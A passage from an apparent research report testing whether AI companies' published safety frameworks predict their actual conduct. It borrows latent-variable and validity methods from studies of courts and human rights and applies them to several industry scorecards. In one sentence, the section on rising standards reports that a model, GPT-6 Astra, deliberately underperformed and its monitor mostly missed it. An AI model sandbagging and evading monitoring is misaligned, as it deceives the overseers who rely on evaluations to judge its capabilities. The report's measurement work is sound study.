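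The main evidence contrasts what the companies' leaders say with how the companies behave in politics. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, often warns about the dangers of AI, but the reviewers found Google "largely uncooperative on policy". Elon Musk has told a court that AI could kill everyone, while xAI stays largely silent on legislation. OpenAI has called for global institutions that could slow AI development, but its co-founder Greg Brockman helped found a political group that has raised more than $125 million and opposes rules such as mandatory safety tests before release. OpenAI says it doesn't directly fund any such group, and it endorsed an AI safety bill in Illinois.

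This is good evidence that a leader's speeches are a poor guide to the company's lobbying, but much weaker evidence about written safety commitments. A company can oppose a law that requires testing, for instance to stay free to change its methods, and still run every test it has promised. Some of the lobbying evidence is also inconsistent. The reviewers criticise OpenAI for opposing SB 53, a California law on AI safety, but the evidence they received lists no public stance by OpenAI on that bill, though it includes a letter in which OpenAI urged the state not to add requirements of its own.

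The evidence on whistleblowing is more relevant because it compares a company's policy with its treatment of people who speak out. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, who faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Her dispute concerns a memoir, however, so it is weak evidence of whether an engineer could report a dangerous model.

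The reviewers also list Alibaba among the companies whose record doesn't match their policy, even though the index faults Alibaba for having no public whistleblowing policy. One of the retaliation complaints in the evidence on Google came from an employee whose claims a tribunal judge later dismissed.

The index also records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. A forecaster relying on the old wording would have been wrong about what the companies still promised. However, changing a pledge is different from breaking it while it is in force, and showing each requires different evidence.

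The institute's own position is a further reason for caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement that the institute describes as its own and that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. These two indicators probably didn't have much effect, since Z.ai got a D even though it answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement.

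A panel that worries about AI may grade every company harshly, which would lower the grades without changing their order. It could also treat some kinds of company unfairly. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises developers who release their model weights and let customers choose the safeguards. The institute published its evidence but kept each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't calculate a kappa to check how consistently the experts judged, as they can for the White House study.

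The panel's grades only partly support its conclusion. Whenever one company got a better grade than another for its safety framework, it got an equal or better grade for risk assessment. But on current harms, Z.ai and Alibaba, which have no published framework, both got a C-, while Meta and xAI, which have frameworks, got a D- and an F. A written framework therefore looks like a fairly good guide to whether a company tests its models, but a poorer guide to the harm its products do.

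The match between the grades for frameworks and tests may be inflated, however, because the same panel gave both. An expert who admired a company's policy may have read its test reports more generously. Companies that publish little also lose marks in both areas, whatever they do in private. A better test would have one group of experts grade the policies and another group, who hadn't read them, grade the evidence of conduct.

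## Combining indicators in a latent-variable model

Experts who graded conduct without reading the policies would still have to combine many indicators into one score. The simplest method is to average them, which works well if researchers have a result for every company on every indicator and all the indicators are equally informative. But for AI developers, some indicators are noisier than others, and researchers have results on different indicators for different companies, covering easy precautions at some and hard ones at others.

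Treating the quantity as a latent variable deals with both problems, as Hanretty and Koop did with formal independence. Researchers estimate how difficult and how informative each indicator is together with where each company stands.

### Easy items and hard items

In the simplest version, every indicator is a yes-or-no item. The probability that a company passes it is

Pr(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(x − t)))

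Here x is how careful the company is, t is the item's threshold and b is its discrimination. A company has a 50% chance of passing when x equals t. In Hanretty and Koop's analysis of regulators, for example, an agency at about 1 on the scale had a 50% chance of having a formal statement of independence in its statute. The chance of passing rises more sharply around the threshold when b is larger.

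Suppose b is 2, a stronger company has x = 1, and a weaker one has x = 0. On an easy item (t = −1), the stronger company passes with probability 0.98 and the weaker one with probability 0.88. On a hard item (t = 1), the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.12. Now suppose a researcher thinks a company is equally likely to be either type, and then learns some of its results.

| What the researcher learns | Average score | Probability that the company is the stronger type |
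|---|---|---|
| It passed the hard item | 100% | 81% |
| It passed the easy item | 100% | 53% |
| It passed one item and failed the other | 50% | 39% |
| It failed the hard item | 0% | 36% |
| It failed the easy item | 0% | 13% |

Passing the hard item favours the stronger type by about 4 to 1 (0.50/0.12), while passing the easy item hardly favours it. Failing the easy item is strong evidence that the company is the weaker type, because the weaker type fails it more than six times as often as the stronger type.

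When a company passes one item and fails the other, the probability is 39% whichever item it passed. More generally, if all items have the same discrimination and every company has a result on each, an average ranks the companies in the same order as the model. An average can mislead when results are incomplete and the items differ in difficulty. A company known only to have passed an easy item and a company known only to have passed a hard one both average 100%, but the evidence that the second is careful is much stronger.

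Differences in noise between items can make a simple average misleading even when the results are complete. Suppose another hard item has a discrimination of only 0.5, so that passing it favours the stronger type by 1.3 to 1. Two companies that each pass one hard item and fail the other both average 50%, but the one that passes the sharp item is the stronger type with probability 77%, compared with 43% for the one that passes the noisy item.

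Items on the White House scorecard differ in how much they help to rank companies. All 16 companies passed the item on reporting capabilities, so it can't help to rank them. Wang and colleagues found that every company except Apple earned the point for reporting inappropriate uses, so Apple's zero counts heavily against it. Apart from Palantir, which got the point automatically, only Anthropic showed that it had a programme for detecting insider threats. This is good evidence for Anthropic if the item discriminates well, but a single pass can't establish that it does, because Anthropic may be the most careful company or just the only one that wrote about its programme.

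Some items look noisy. OpenAI came first overall but did not earn the point for reporting its model's limitations, while Inflection and Stability AI, which scored only 37% overall, both did. If other companies' results on this item also had little relation to their overall scores, the latent-variable model would give it a low discrimination, and it would have little effect on any company's estimate.

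### Measuring the independence of courts

Linzer and Staton (2015), in *A Global Measure of Judicial Independence, 1948–2012*, used a fuller version of this model to estimate how independent courts actually were in 200 countries. Many of the countries did not exist for the whole period, which left 9,815 country-years. Of the eight indicators, five came from researchers who had set out to assess courts, and three were indirect, such as the share of a country's money held in banks. Complete data would have contained 78,520 values, but 58% were missing. One indicator was missing for 94% of country-years, while a rating of how far a country's rules constrain its executive was missing for only 14%.

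They first converted every indicator into ordered categories. For instance, the share of money in banks became a rating from 1 to 8. This avoids assuming that a rise from 40% to 50% indicates as much about the courts as a rise from 80% to 90%.

They then related each rating to the country's latent independence, x, with a graded response equation:

Pr(rating = m) = L(β(τₘ − x)) − L(β(τₘ₋₁ − x)), where L(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

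β is the indicator's discrimination, and τₘ is the threshold between category m and the one above it. Each indicator has its own β and its own thresholds. With only two categories, this becomes the yes-or-no equation.

If an indicator has three categories, thresholds at 0.3 and 0.7, and a discrimination of 5, a country at x = 0.5 has a 27% chance of getting the lowest rating, 46% the middle and 27% the highest. With a discrimination of 12, it would get the middle rating 83% of the time. Linzer and Staton estimated discriminations from 3.0 to 12.2, so both values are realistic.

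The thresholds show how the indicators' scales line up. A country with 70% of its money in banks probably still has courts with little independence, while one with more than 90% is likely to be near the top. Averaging the raw numbers would make 70% a fairly good score.

Linzer and Staton restricted x to between 0 and 1. A court that merely reflects the government's interests can't become any less independent, and they saw little meaning in calling a court more independent than one that can constrain the government on every issue. The upper limit makes less sense for AI developers, because new dangers will call for new precautions. But Linzer and Staton found that a bounded scale may do little harm even if the underlying quantity has no limits.

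The model then connects the years by assuming, before it uses a year's indicators, that x is probably close to its value the year before. This is called a random walk, because x can drift in either direction from its last value. Linzer and Staton estimated separately how much each country's x tends to vary from year to year, so Argentina's estimates can swing while those of the United States barely change. If a country has data for 1960–70 and from 1975 on, the model estimates 1971–74 from the years on either side.

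The random walk is a prior, an assumption about how likely different values are before considering the data. Combining the model's priors with the data gives a range of plausible values for each country-year. Linzer and Staton reported 80% intervals, meaning that the true value has an 80% chance of being inside the interval if the model and its priors are right. When a country has few indicators, its estimate depends more on the prior.

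Cuba illustrates the advantage of a latent-variable model over an average. One of the eight indicators rates law and order, on which Cuba scored high because the country is orderly. Cuba's average jumped as soon as this indicator became available in the 1980s. The model's estimate hardly moved, because the indicator had low discrimination and was inconsistent with the others. Venezuela's average plunged in 1980 and 2009 and recovered a year later each time, while the model showed a gradual decline under Hugo Chávez.

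Still, Linzer and Staton consider averaging indicators acceptable "in a pinch" and better than choosing one arbitrarily. When they applied their method to ten ratings of democracy, its estimates correlated at 0.96 with a simple average of them.

The indicator with the highest discrimination was the rating of constraints on the executive, which covers much more than courts. Discrimination measures how closely an indicator follows whatever the indicators have in common, which may not be judicial independence, so Linzer and Staton insist that researchers need a good theoretical reason for including each indicator.

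### When standards rise

Scores from different years are comparable only if the standard stays the same. Researchers who study political repression usually rely on annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department. According to scores based on those reports, governments' use of torture, killing and political imprisonment hardly changed over 35 years. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argues that governments improved, but monitors became stricter, looking harder for abuse, looking in more places and counting more acts as abuse.

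The State Department's section on torture in Guatemala grew from 329 words in 1981 to 562 in 1991 and 3,669 in 2001. Coders who relied on such reports rated torture there as frequent in 1981, less frequent in 1991 and frequent again in 2001. The worse rating in 2001 could reflect more torture or just more thorough reporting.

In the yes-or-no equation, the probability of passing depends only on the difference between x and t. If every government improves by one point and every threshold rises by the same amount, the scores stay the same. To distinguish better conduct from a stricter standard, researchers need some items whose thresholds stay fixed.

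Fariss used 13 indicators. Eight came from the annual reports, which the monitors never revise. The other five recorded whether extreme events such as genocide or political executions had occurred, and their compilers update them as evidence emerges. Fariss let the thresholds of the report-based indicators change from year to year but kept those of the event-based ones fixed. With this change, the estimates showed governments improving since the late 1970s. The new model also predicted the indicators, especially the event-based ones, better than a model that kept all thresholds fixed.

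The correction also reversed a finding about formal commitments. With fixed thresholds, countries that had ratified the UN Convention Against Torture appeared to treat people worse than similar countries that hadn't, but with changing thresholds they appeared to treat them better. The evidence for the new association was weak (p just under 0.10), but the association differed clearly from the old one (p < 0.004). Fariss doesn't claim that the treaty caused the better treatment, since governments that already respect rights may be more likely to ratify. *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017) makes a similar argument about UN human rights treaties more generally.

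All this depends on the records of extreme events having kept a constant standard, and other political scientists dispute Fariss's conclusion.

System cards have the same problem as the human rights reports. OpenAI disclosed that its monitor had mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's deliberate underperformance, but a company that never tested for this would have no failure to disclose. If researchers scored both companies' cards by the failures they disclosed, the company that tested more would look worse.

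Having today's scorers regrade the old cards would correct for changes in scorers' expectations, but the old cards would still contain less information. Researchers also need items that mean the same thing in 2026 as they did in 2023, such as how many days after a release the company published its card and how many days outside testers had with the model.

### When scorers differ

Two scorers can grade the same conduct differently. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts to rate political institutions around the world, typically with about five experts for each country and year. On one question, they rate how far a government respects freedom from political killings, on a scale from 0 to 4. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) explain in *The V–Dem Measurement Model* that one expert may answer "somewhat" where another would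 answer "mostly".

V-Dem's model therefore gives each expert their own thresholds and reliability. Suppose a lenient expert answers "mostly respected" for any country above 0.4 on the latent scale, and a strict one only for countries above 0.7. If both place a country at 0.5, they will give it different ratings even though they agree. Once researchers know the experts' thresholds, they can see that the two ratings are consistent.

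To estimate how strict experts are, researchers need some of them to rate the same countries. This is difficult in V-Dem because most experts rate only one country. There are so few AI developers that every scorer could score them all, as both scorers did for the White House scorecard. In the SaferAI assessment, the initial scorer for governance was different from the one for the other dimensions. If one scorer was stricter, readers can't distinguish that from a real difference between governance and the other dimensions.

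Pemstein and colleagues also note that experts often give one rating to a whole stretch of years, which V-Dem's software lets them do by clicking and dragging. Twenty identical yearly ratings may therefore reflect a single judgement, and any mistake in it will appear 20 times. A scorer who grades ten releases by one company in an afternoon could similarly repeat one mistake across all ten.

V-Dem tried using a random walk to link each year's estimate to the previous year's, but rejected it. In a trial on political killings, Germany's high scores after the war pulled up its estimates for the years of the Holocaust, although every expert had given those years the lowest rating. Linzer and Staton recommend splitting a country's record in two when researchers know of a sudden break. AI companies can also change abruptly, such as when a new owner takes over, so researchers should split a company's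 record at such events or avoid the random walk.

### A design for AI developers

A statistical model of AI developers needs two latent variables, one for how strict a company's policy is and one for its conduct. Each observation would be a single AI model release. Researchers would record the policy in force on the release date and what the company did before and after the release.

1. *Strictness of the text, S.* The probability that a policy contains provision k is L(aₖ(S − uₖ)), where uₖ is the provision's threshold and aₖ its discrimination.
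2. *Conduct, C.* The probability that the company takes precaution m is L(bₘ(C − tₘ)).
3. *Grouping by company.* Each release has its own S and C, which vary around the company's typical levels.
4. *Correlation, ρ.* This is the correlation between companies' typical strictness and their typical conduct.
5. *Disclosure.* The probability that outsiders learn whether a company took a precaution is L(d + o + g × y). Here d is how readily such facts become public in general, o is how open the company is, and y is 1 if it took the precaution and 0 if it didn't. If companies disclose good news more readily than bad, g is positive.

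The correlation is the closest measure of whether stricter policies go with better conduct. It means little unless researchers check every company for the same precautions, whether or not the company promised them. If the items instead measured whether each company kept its promises, companies with demanding promises would face harder items than companies with modest ones.

The text half of the model scores a missing commitment as zero, while the conduct half treats missing evidence as unknown. Researchers should leave out items that don't apply.

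The disclosure term determines how much researchers should infer from silence. Suppose half of all companies take a certain precaution. If 80% of those that take it say so, and 20% of those that skip it admit skipping it, then a silent company has a 20% chance of having taken it (0.1 out of 0.5). If only 30% of those that take it say so, and 10% of those that skip it admit skipping it, the chance is 44% (0.35 out of 0.8). Scoring silence as zero would underestimate the chance in both cases, but by much more in the second.

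Researchers can't estimate g from company documents alone, because they don't see the facts that companies keep quiet about. They would need facts from other sources, such as outside testers, court cases or inspections. Until they have enough of these, they should try several values of g and report whether the conclusion changes.

The model should have separate thresholds for each scorer. It should let thresholds change over time for items that call for judgement, but keep them fixed for items such as publication dates.

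### What a dozen companies can tell us

Suppose researchers fit this model to twelve companies and the scores for strictness and conduct correlate at 0.5. Even if the scores were perfectly accurate, the 95% interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.8.

Prior opinions therefore matter a great deal. A sceptic might expect no correlation and be 95% sure that it lies between about −0.5 and 0.5. An optimist might expect a correlation of 0.5 and be 95% sure that it lies between about 0 and 0.8. The table shows what each should conclude from the same data.

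| Prior opinion | Estimate from 12 companies | 95% interval | Estimate from 100 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −0.10 to 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Sceptic | 0.24 | −0.19 to 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Optimist | 0.50 | 0.11 to 0.76 | 0.50 |

With twelve companies, the optimist can rule out a correlation of zero and the sceptic can't, but with 100 they almost agree. Anyone who publishes a single estimate from a dozen companies should therefore also publish the prior, and preferably the results under several other priors.

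Measurement error is a further problem because it weakens the observed correlation. If error accounts for 10% of the variation in the text scores and 40% of the variation in the conduct scores, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.37. A latent-variable model can correct for this, but the corrected estimate will be less certain than the table suggests.

Counting releases instead of companies helps only a little. Suppose each of the twelve companies has ten releases under an unchanging policy, and 80% of the variation in conduct is between companies. The 120 releases then provide about as much information about the correlation as 15 independent ones (120/(1 + 9 × 0.8)).

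The discriminations are also hard to estimate. In the White House scorecard, only OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the two highest totals, showed that their red-teaming covered every danger the commitment named. Because this item separates the top two companies perfectly from the rest, a discrimination of 50 fits the data about as well as one of 500, and the item's weight depends on the prior. Even with thousands of country-years, Linzer and Staton had to use fairly informative priors to keep their discriminations from growing unrealistically large.

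### Measuring openness by mistake

A more serious problem would remain even with many companies. If all the conduct items come from companies' own documents, as in the White House scorecard, the latent variable may reflect how open a company is rather than how careful it is.

Suppose a secretive company takes nine out of ten precautions but publishes evidence of only three, while an open company takes five and publishes evidence of all five. A model that counted precautions without published evidence as not taken would rank the open company higher. Adding 90 similar items from company documents would make this wrong ranking appear more certain.

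The statistical results would look good despite the mistake. Open companies do pass more of the items, so the items would correlate with each other and have high discriminations. In Cuba's case, the indicator of law and order had little effect because the other indicators conflicted with it. If all eight had measured law and order, the model would have given Cuba's courts a high score with a narrow interval.

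The disclosure term helps only if some of the evidence comes from outside the companies. Outside testers' findings or an anonymous staff survey would depend less on what a company chooses to publish. If a company scores well on its own documents and badly on the outside evidence, the model can attribute part of the good score to openness. The model needs more than one outside indicator, because with only one, researchers couldn't tell whether a mismatch with the documents came from selective publishing or from noise in the indicator.

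Relying on one document for several items causes a related error. Latent-variable models usually assume that two items are related only because both reflect the latent variable. If a scorer credits a developer with two hard items because of the same paragraph in a system card, the model will treat them as separate evidence. The odds in favour of the stronger type will then rise to almost 18 to 1 (4.2 × 4.2) instead of about 4 to 1. Researchers should merge such items or add a term for the document they share.

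### What more data would cure

Different kinds of data would solve different problems.

| More of what | What would improve | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | The estimate of the correlation | Bias from companies choosing what to publish |
| Releases by the same companies | Each company's scores, and evidence of whether its conduct changes when its policy does | The small number of companies |
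| Scorers | Estimates of how strict and reliable each scorer is | Gaps in the evidence that all the scorers see |
| Items from company documents | Precision about what companies publish | Confusion between openness and care |
| Evidence from outsiders | The separation of openness from conduct | Uncertainty about what a company would have done without its policy |

Companies are the hardest to add because so few develop the most advanced models. Researchers could include smaller developers, but these often face less pressure to release quickly. A correlation across 100 mostly small companies might not hold for the handful whose models are the most dangerous.

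For now, a latent-variable model would be most useful for showing how uncertain the scores are. V-Dem's *Methodology* treats a difference between two scores as more than measurement error when their intervals don't overlap. This rule would probably separate the top of a ranking of AI developers from the bottom but leave many neighbouring companies tied. Researchers who don't want to fit a model could publish a simple average, which is Linzer and Staton's fallback. They should also show every company's result on every item, so that readers can see whether a high score came from hard items or easy ones.

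## Checking whether the measures are valid

A statistical model can estimate a score very precisely and still measure the wrong thing, for instance how open a company is instead of how careful. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, call a measurement valid when its scores "meaningfully capture the ideas contained in the corresponding concept". Researchers who score AI developers can check this in four ways:

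1. *Content:* whether the measure covers everything that belongs to the concept and nothing that doesn't.
2. *Convergence:* whether different measures of the same concept agree with each other, and agree less with measures of other concepts.
3. *Construct:* whether the measure is related to other things in the way that an accepted theory says the concept is.
4. *Prediction:* whether the scores forecast what happens later.

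Adcock and Collier treat content, convergence and construct as the main types of validity check. Checking prediction comes from an older tradition in psychological testing, and they regard comparing a measure with a trusted outcome as a special case of convergence. Prediction needs a separate check for AI developers because outsiders read their policies as forecasts. No single check is enough, since a measure can pass one and fail another.

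### Promises inside a measure of conduct

A measure of conduct fails the content check if it also measures promises. The political scientists Cingranelli and Richards set out to rate how independent courts are in practice. But Ríos-Figueroa and Staton point out that the top rating also requires formal rules, such as terms of at least seven years for the highest judges. A country also gets a lower rating if its chief executive could dismiss judges at will, even if no judges were dismissed that year. A researcher who compares this score with countries' constitutions may find a relationship simply because both include the same rules.

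In this case the damage looks small. The score correlates at 0.32, 0.26 and 0.31 with three indexes of formal independence. Howard and Carey used the same kind of source without requiring those formal rules, and their score correlates with the same indexes at 0.40, 0.18 and 0.32.

The problem could be larger for AI developers. One of the six areas in the Future of Life Institute's index is the quality of a company's safety framework, and another includes whether the company signed the Seoul pledge and the EU's code of practice. If the six grades were unrelated to each other and varied equally, the framework grade would still correlate with the overall grade at 1/√6, or about 0.41, because it makes up a sixth of it. If the other five grades rose and fell together but remained unrelated to the framework grade, the correlation would be 1/√26, or about 0.20. A test of whether frameworks predict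 conduct would therefore need to remove frameworks and pledges from the index before using it to measure conduct.

The White House scorecard has the same fault, though it is less visible. Wang and colleagues included safety frameworks among the documents they searched for evidence that companies had kept their commitments. Anthropic earned its point for insider threat detection because its security standard described a programme for it. A security standard lists what a company requires of itself, so the description is closer to another promise than to proof that Anthropic kept its original commitment.

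SaferAI had the opposite problem, because its measure of promises also included conduct. In its first assessment, in 2024, it scored system cards and research papers along with the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues dropped these sources, partly because a paper may describe something that a company did only once. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but if its current framework doesn't mention the practice, readers can't tell whether it continues. The narrower score is better suited to testing whether commitments predict conduct.

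A measure can also fail the content check by leaving something out. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. A company with poor security could therefore get a good grade.

### Agreement that comes from a shared source

Three of the ten measures of actual judicial independence come from the same US State Department reports, and they correlate with each other at between 0.69 and 0.75. Researchers often take such agreement as a sign that all the measures are right. But if the State Department described an ally's courts too favorably, all three teams would probably overrate those courts and still agree with each other.

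Most of the agreement among the three measures is probably real, since one of them agrees about as closely with the survey of company executives as the three do with each other. This comparison is rough because the correlations among the three are rank correlations and the one with the survey is not.

Ríos-Figueroa and Staton found another reason to distrust agreement between measures. The measures they compared tended to agree more about richer countries than poorer ones, and several lacked data mainly for poorer countries. Researchers who repeat an analysis with several measures are therefore mostly checking it on countries where the measures already agree.

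The same could happen with AI developers. SaferAI scored only companies that had published frameworks, so it left out six that had promised one at Seoul but had not published it. Raters may agree about Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish a great deal, but disagree widely about companies that publish almost nothing.

Organizations that rate AI companies also share sources. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade safety frameworks, although its own panel did the grading. For the five companies that both assessed, SaferAI's overall scores and the panel's framework grades correlate at about 0.90 (our calculation, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.99). This correlation supports either measure less than it would if the panel had worked without SaferAI's material, because the panel might never have seen a passage that SaferAI missed. The institute also used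 AI Lab Watch's list of safety research in its grades for existential safety. Averaging all three scorecards would therefore count some of the evidence twice.

Combining measures in a latent-variable model doesn't solve this. Epperly's *Measures of De Facto Judicial Independence* examines two measures built this way, Linzer and Staton's and V-Dem's, partly by comparing them with the historical record, and finds significant problems with the validity of both.

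Researchers should also check that a measure does not correlate too strongly with measures of something else. The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suits this check because it measures only how transparent AI companies are. If a conduct score correlates more strongly with that index than with other conduct scores, it probably measures transparency. The White House scorecard might well fail this check, since Wang and colleagues based their method on an earlier edition of the index and gave points only for published evidence.

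### Why raters disagree about Meta

Raters can also disagree without any of them making a mistake. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta and Google DeepMind almost the same score, but they note that AI Lab Watch rated Google DeepMind four times as high as Meta.

| Rater | What the rater assessed | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | The wording of the safety framework | 21% | 20% |
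| AI Lab Watch | Public information on what the company does for safety | 5% | 20% |
| Future of Life Institute, framework grade | The quality of the safety framework | C- | C |
| Future of Life Institute, overall grade | Frameworks, testing, harms, governance and more | D+ | C |

Meta did well with SaferAI because its framework has more explicit commitments on risk modelling (working out how a model could lead to a disaster) and more detailed commitments on monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind more often left itself a choice, with phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

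AI Lab Watch lists actions that companies could take to improve safety and collects public information on whether they take them. In a July 2025 copy of the scorecard, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26% and Meta 0% for planning, which covers preparing for dangerous capabilities that might arrive soon. He also counted things like safety research, which a framework score does not measure.

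Adcock and Collier distinguish disputes about measurement from disputes about which concept to measure, and the two scores seem to differ mostly because they measure different concepts. Both could be right if Meta wrote as good a policy as Google DeepMind but did less for safety. Meta's policy would then mislead forecasters who took it at face value.

However, the gap in AI Lab Watch's scores is too uncertain to prove that. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers", though he thought they were much better than nothing. The Future of Life Institute's panel and SaferAI both assessed frameworks alone, and they ranked Meta and Google DeepMind in opposite orders, with a small difference each time.

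Scores for the same company can also change a good deal within a year. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), a July evidence sheet with criteria much like SaferAI's, gave Meta 33% and Google DeepMind 17% for identifying risks. SaferAI later gave them 23% and 22%, which cut Meta's lead from 16 points to one. xAI rose from 5% to 22%, probably because it published a new framework in between. For Meta, the policy, the criteria or the scorers' judgement may have changed. The later scorers could grade Meta's older policy to find out which.

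### Assuming a theory to test a measure

For the construct check, researchers start from a causal claim they already believe and see whether the measure fits it. Adcock and Collier sum this up as "Assume the Hypothesis, Evaluate the Measure". For example, many economists believe that courts and other institutions that protect property make countries richer. Ríos-Figueroa and Staton reran a well-known study of this claim, replacing its measure of institutions with measures of judicial independence. Seven of the nine measures of actual independence had a statistically significant relationship with income at the loose 10% level, compared with one of the three measures of formal independence.

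Few causal claims about AI developers are well established, but a plausible one is that companies that put more effort into safeguards release models that are harder to misuse. Researchers could ask outside testers to attack each company's model with the same budget, then check whether models from companies with higher conduct scores withstand the attacks better. If they don't, either the conduct score or the claim could be wrong. Adcock and Collier suggest using a tentative claim like this one to choose between two measures rather than to reject one outright. If two conduct scores disagree about which companies are careful, the one that fits the attack results better is probably the better measure.

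Researchers would be reasoning in a circle if they checked a policy score by assuming that strict policies lead to careful conduct, and then used the score to show that they do. They need a different assumption, for example that companies write more detailed policies when a legal deadline approaches. The Future of Life Institute reports that several developers published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. If a measure of policy detail didn't rise for those frameworks, researchers would have reason to doubt it.

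### Eight companies with two scores each

Eight companies have both a SaferAI score for their framework and a score for keeping their 2023 White House commitments, so we can compare their written frameworks directly with their conduct.

| Company | Framework score | White House points, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 24 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 25 |
| Meta | 21% | 20 |
| Google | 20% | 23 |
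| Microsoft | 18% | 22 |
| Amazon | 18% | 20 |
| Nvidia | 16% | 15 |
| Cohere | 8% | 13 |

The correlation is strong. With x for the framework score, y for the White House points and bars for their averages (21 and 20.25):

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²) = 219 / √(526 × 127.5) ≈ 0.85

The 95% interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.97. We calculated it from the published scores; neither team reported it.

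The correlation depends heavily on a few companies. Without Nvidia and Cohere, it falls to about 0.79, and its interval (−0.05 to 0.98) includes zero. Among the four companies in the middle (Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon), there is almost no correlation. The scores separate Anthropic and OpenAI from Nvidia and Cohere, but most people who follow the industry could have made that distinction without reading any policies.

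Even a correlation of 0.85 across many companies would not show that policies predict conduct, because the conduct measured here came before the policies. Wang and colleagues used evidence up to the end of 2024, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not adopt the versions that SaferAI scored until April and May 2025. The companies may have been writing down what they already did. If so, the policies would be informative about past conduct but might add nothing to the companies' record as a guide to future conduct.

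Both scores also rest on what companies publish, so a company that documents everything would do well on both, regardless of how careful it is in private. Wang and colleagues accepted frameworks as evidence, so the same kind of text may have counted towards both scores.

Size and resources could also affect both scores. Wealth alone is a poor explanation, because Nvidia is one of the richest companies in the world and came near the bottom on both. Being a leading developer of advanced models is a better explanation. The six companies other than Nvidia and Cohere are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, which has published technical reports intended partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments. If a common cause like this correlated at 0.92 with each score, it would produce a correlation of about 0.85 between them (0.92 × 0.92), even if policies had no direct connection with conduct.

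The comparison is weak evidence that the two scores are not just noise, but a forecaster can't use it to judge how much to rely on a new policy.

### Past conduct as the rival forecast

A policy has predictive value only if it helps people forecast better than they could without it, and past conduct alone may already forecast well. The Future of Life Institute scored eight companies in both its winter 2025 and summer 2026 indexes. Anthropic went from 2.67 to 2.66, OpenAI from 2.31 to 2.28 and Google DeepMind from 2.08 to 2.01. The lower-ranked companies moved more, with xAI falling from 1.17 to 0.65 and Meta rising from 1.10 to 1.32. Across all eight, the old and new scores correlate at about 0.96. Predicting no change would have been off by an average of 0.22 grade points.

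Part of this stability comes from how the companies were graded, because the panel stayed largely the same and 35 of the 37 indicators carried over. The scores also include the quality of the frameworks, so they don't measure conduct alone. Still, a forecast of no change for the top three companies would have been accurate enough that using their policies could have improved it only slightly. Policies might be more useful for predicting what a new developer with no record will do.

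### A proper forecasting test

A fair test would need five steps:

1. *Freeze the text.* Researchers save a dated copy of each company's policy before its next major release. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for hacking. The final version, published that August, no longer contained them. A researcher who read only the final version would have missed this.
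2. *List the forecasts.* Researchers write yes-or-no questions about the release, with a deadline and a rule for what counts as a yes. They ask the same questions about every company, including those that promised nothing on the point. METR's comparison of policies is a good source of questions. For example, nine companies' policies cover how often they will evaluate their models, and those of Cohere, xAI and Nvidia don't, so researchers can ask whether the nine really test more often.
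3. *Make two sets of forecasts.* Researchers assign forecasters at random to two groups. Both groups see the companies' past conduct, but only one sees the policies. The researchers keep the questions and forecasts sealed until after the release, so that companies can't adjust their conduct to them.
4. *Judge the conduct separately.* Coders who haven't seen the policies or the forecasts decide what each company did, using evidence from outside the company where possible. At least two coders judge every item, and the researchers report how often they agreed.
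5. *Compare the errors.* Researchers calculate each group's average error and see whether the policies reduced it.

Coders will often find no evidence either way. The *AI Pluralism Index*, which rates AI producers on matters such as public participation and accountability, handles this by reporting two scores. The first is a lower bound that counts unknown items as unmet. The second uses only the items that could be determined, and is reported with the number of those items. If a company took 12 of 30 precautions, skipped 3 and left no evidence about the other 15, its lower bound would be 40% and its second score would be 80%, based on half the items. In a forecasting test, researchers could count every unknown item first as a no and then as a yes, and check whether the policies still improved the forecasts.

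The standard measure of error for such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average squared error used earlier for companies A and B:

B = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a company's policy promises a timely system card, published tests and monitoring of internal use, but doesn't mention outside testers. The two groups might make these average forecasts about its next release.

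| Question | Forecast from past conduct | Forecast from past conduct and policy | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it publish a system card by release day? | 80% | 90% | Yes |
| Will it publish tests for biological and cyber risks? | 60% | 80% | Yes |
| Will outside testers get at least ten working days? | 40% | 30% | No |
| Will it monitor all internal use before release? | 50% | 60% | No |
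| **Brier score** | **0.153** | **0.125** | |

Having the policy reduced the forecast error by about 18%. It helped on three questions, including the one about outside testers, where the lack of a promise was informative. It made the forecast worse on the last question because the company broke its promise. If the second group had trusted that promise enough to answer 70%, its score would have been 0.158, slightly worse than the score of the group without the policy. Forecasters therefore need to know both what the company promised and how reliable each kind of promise is.

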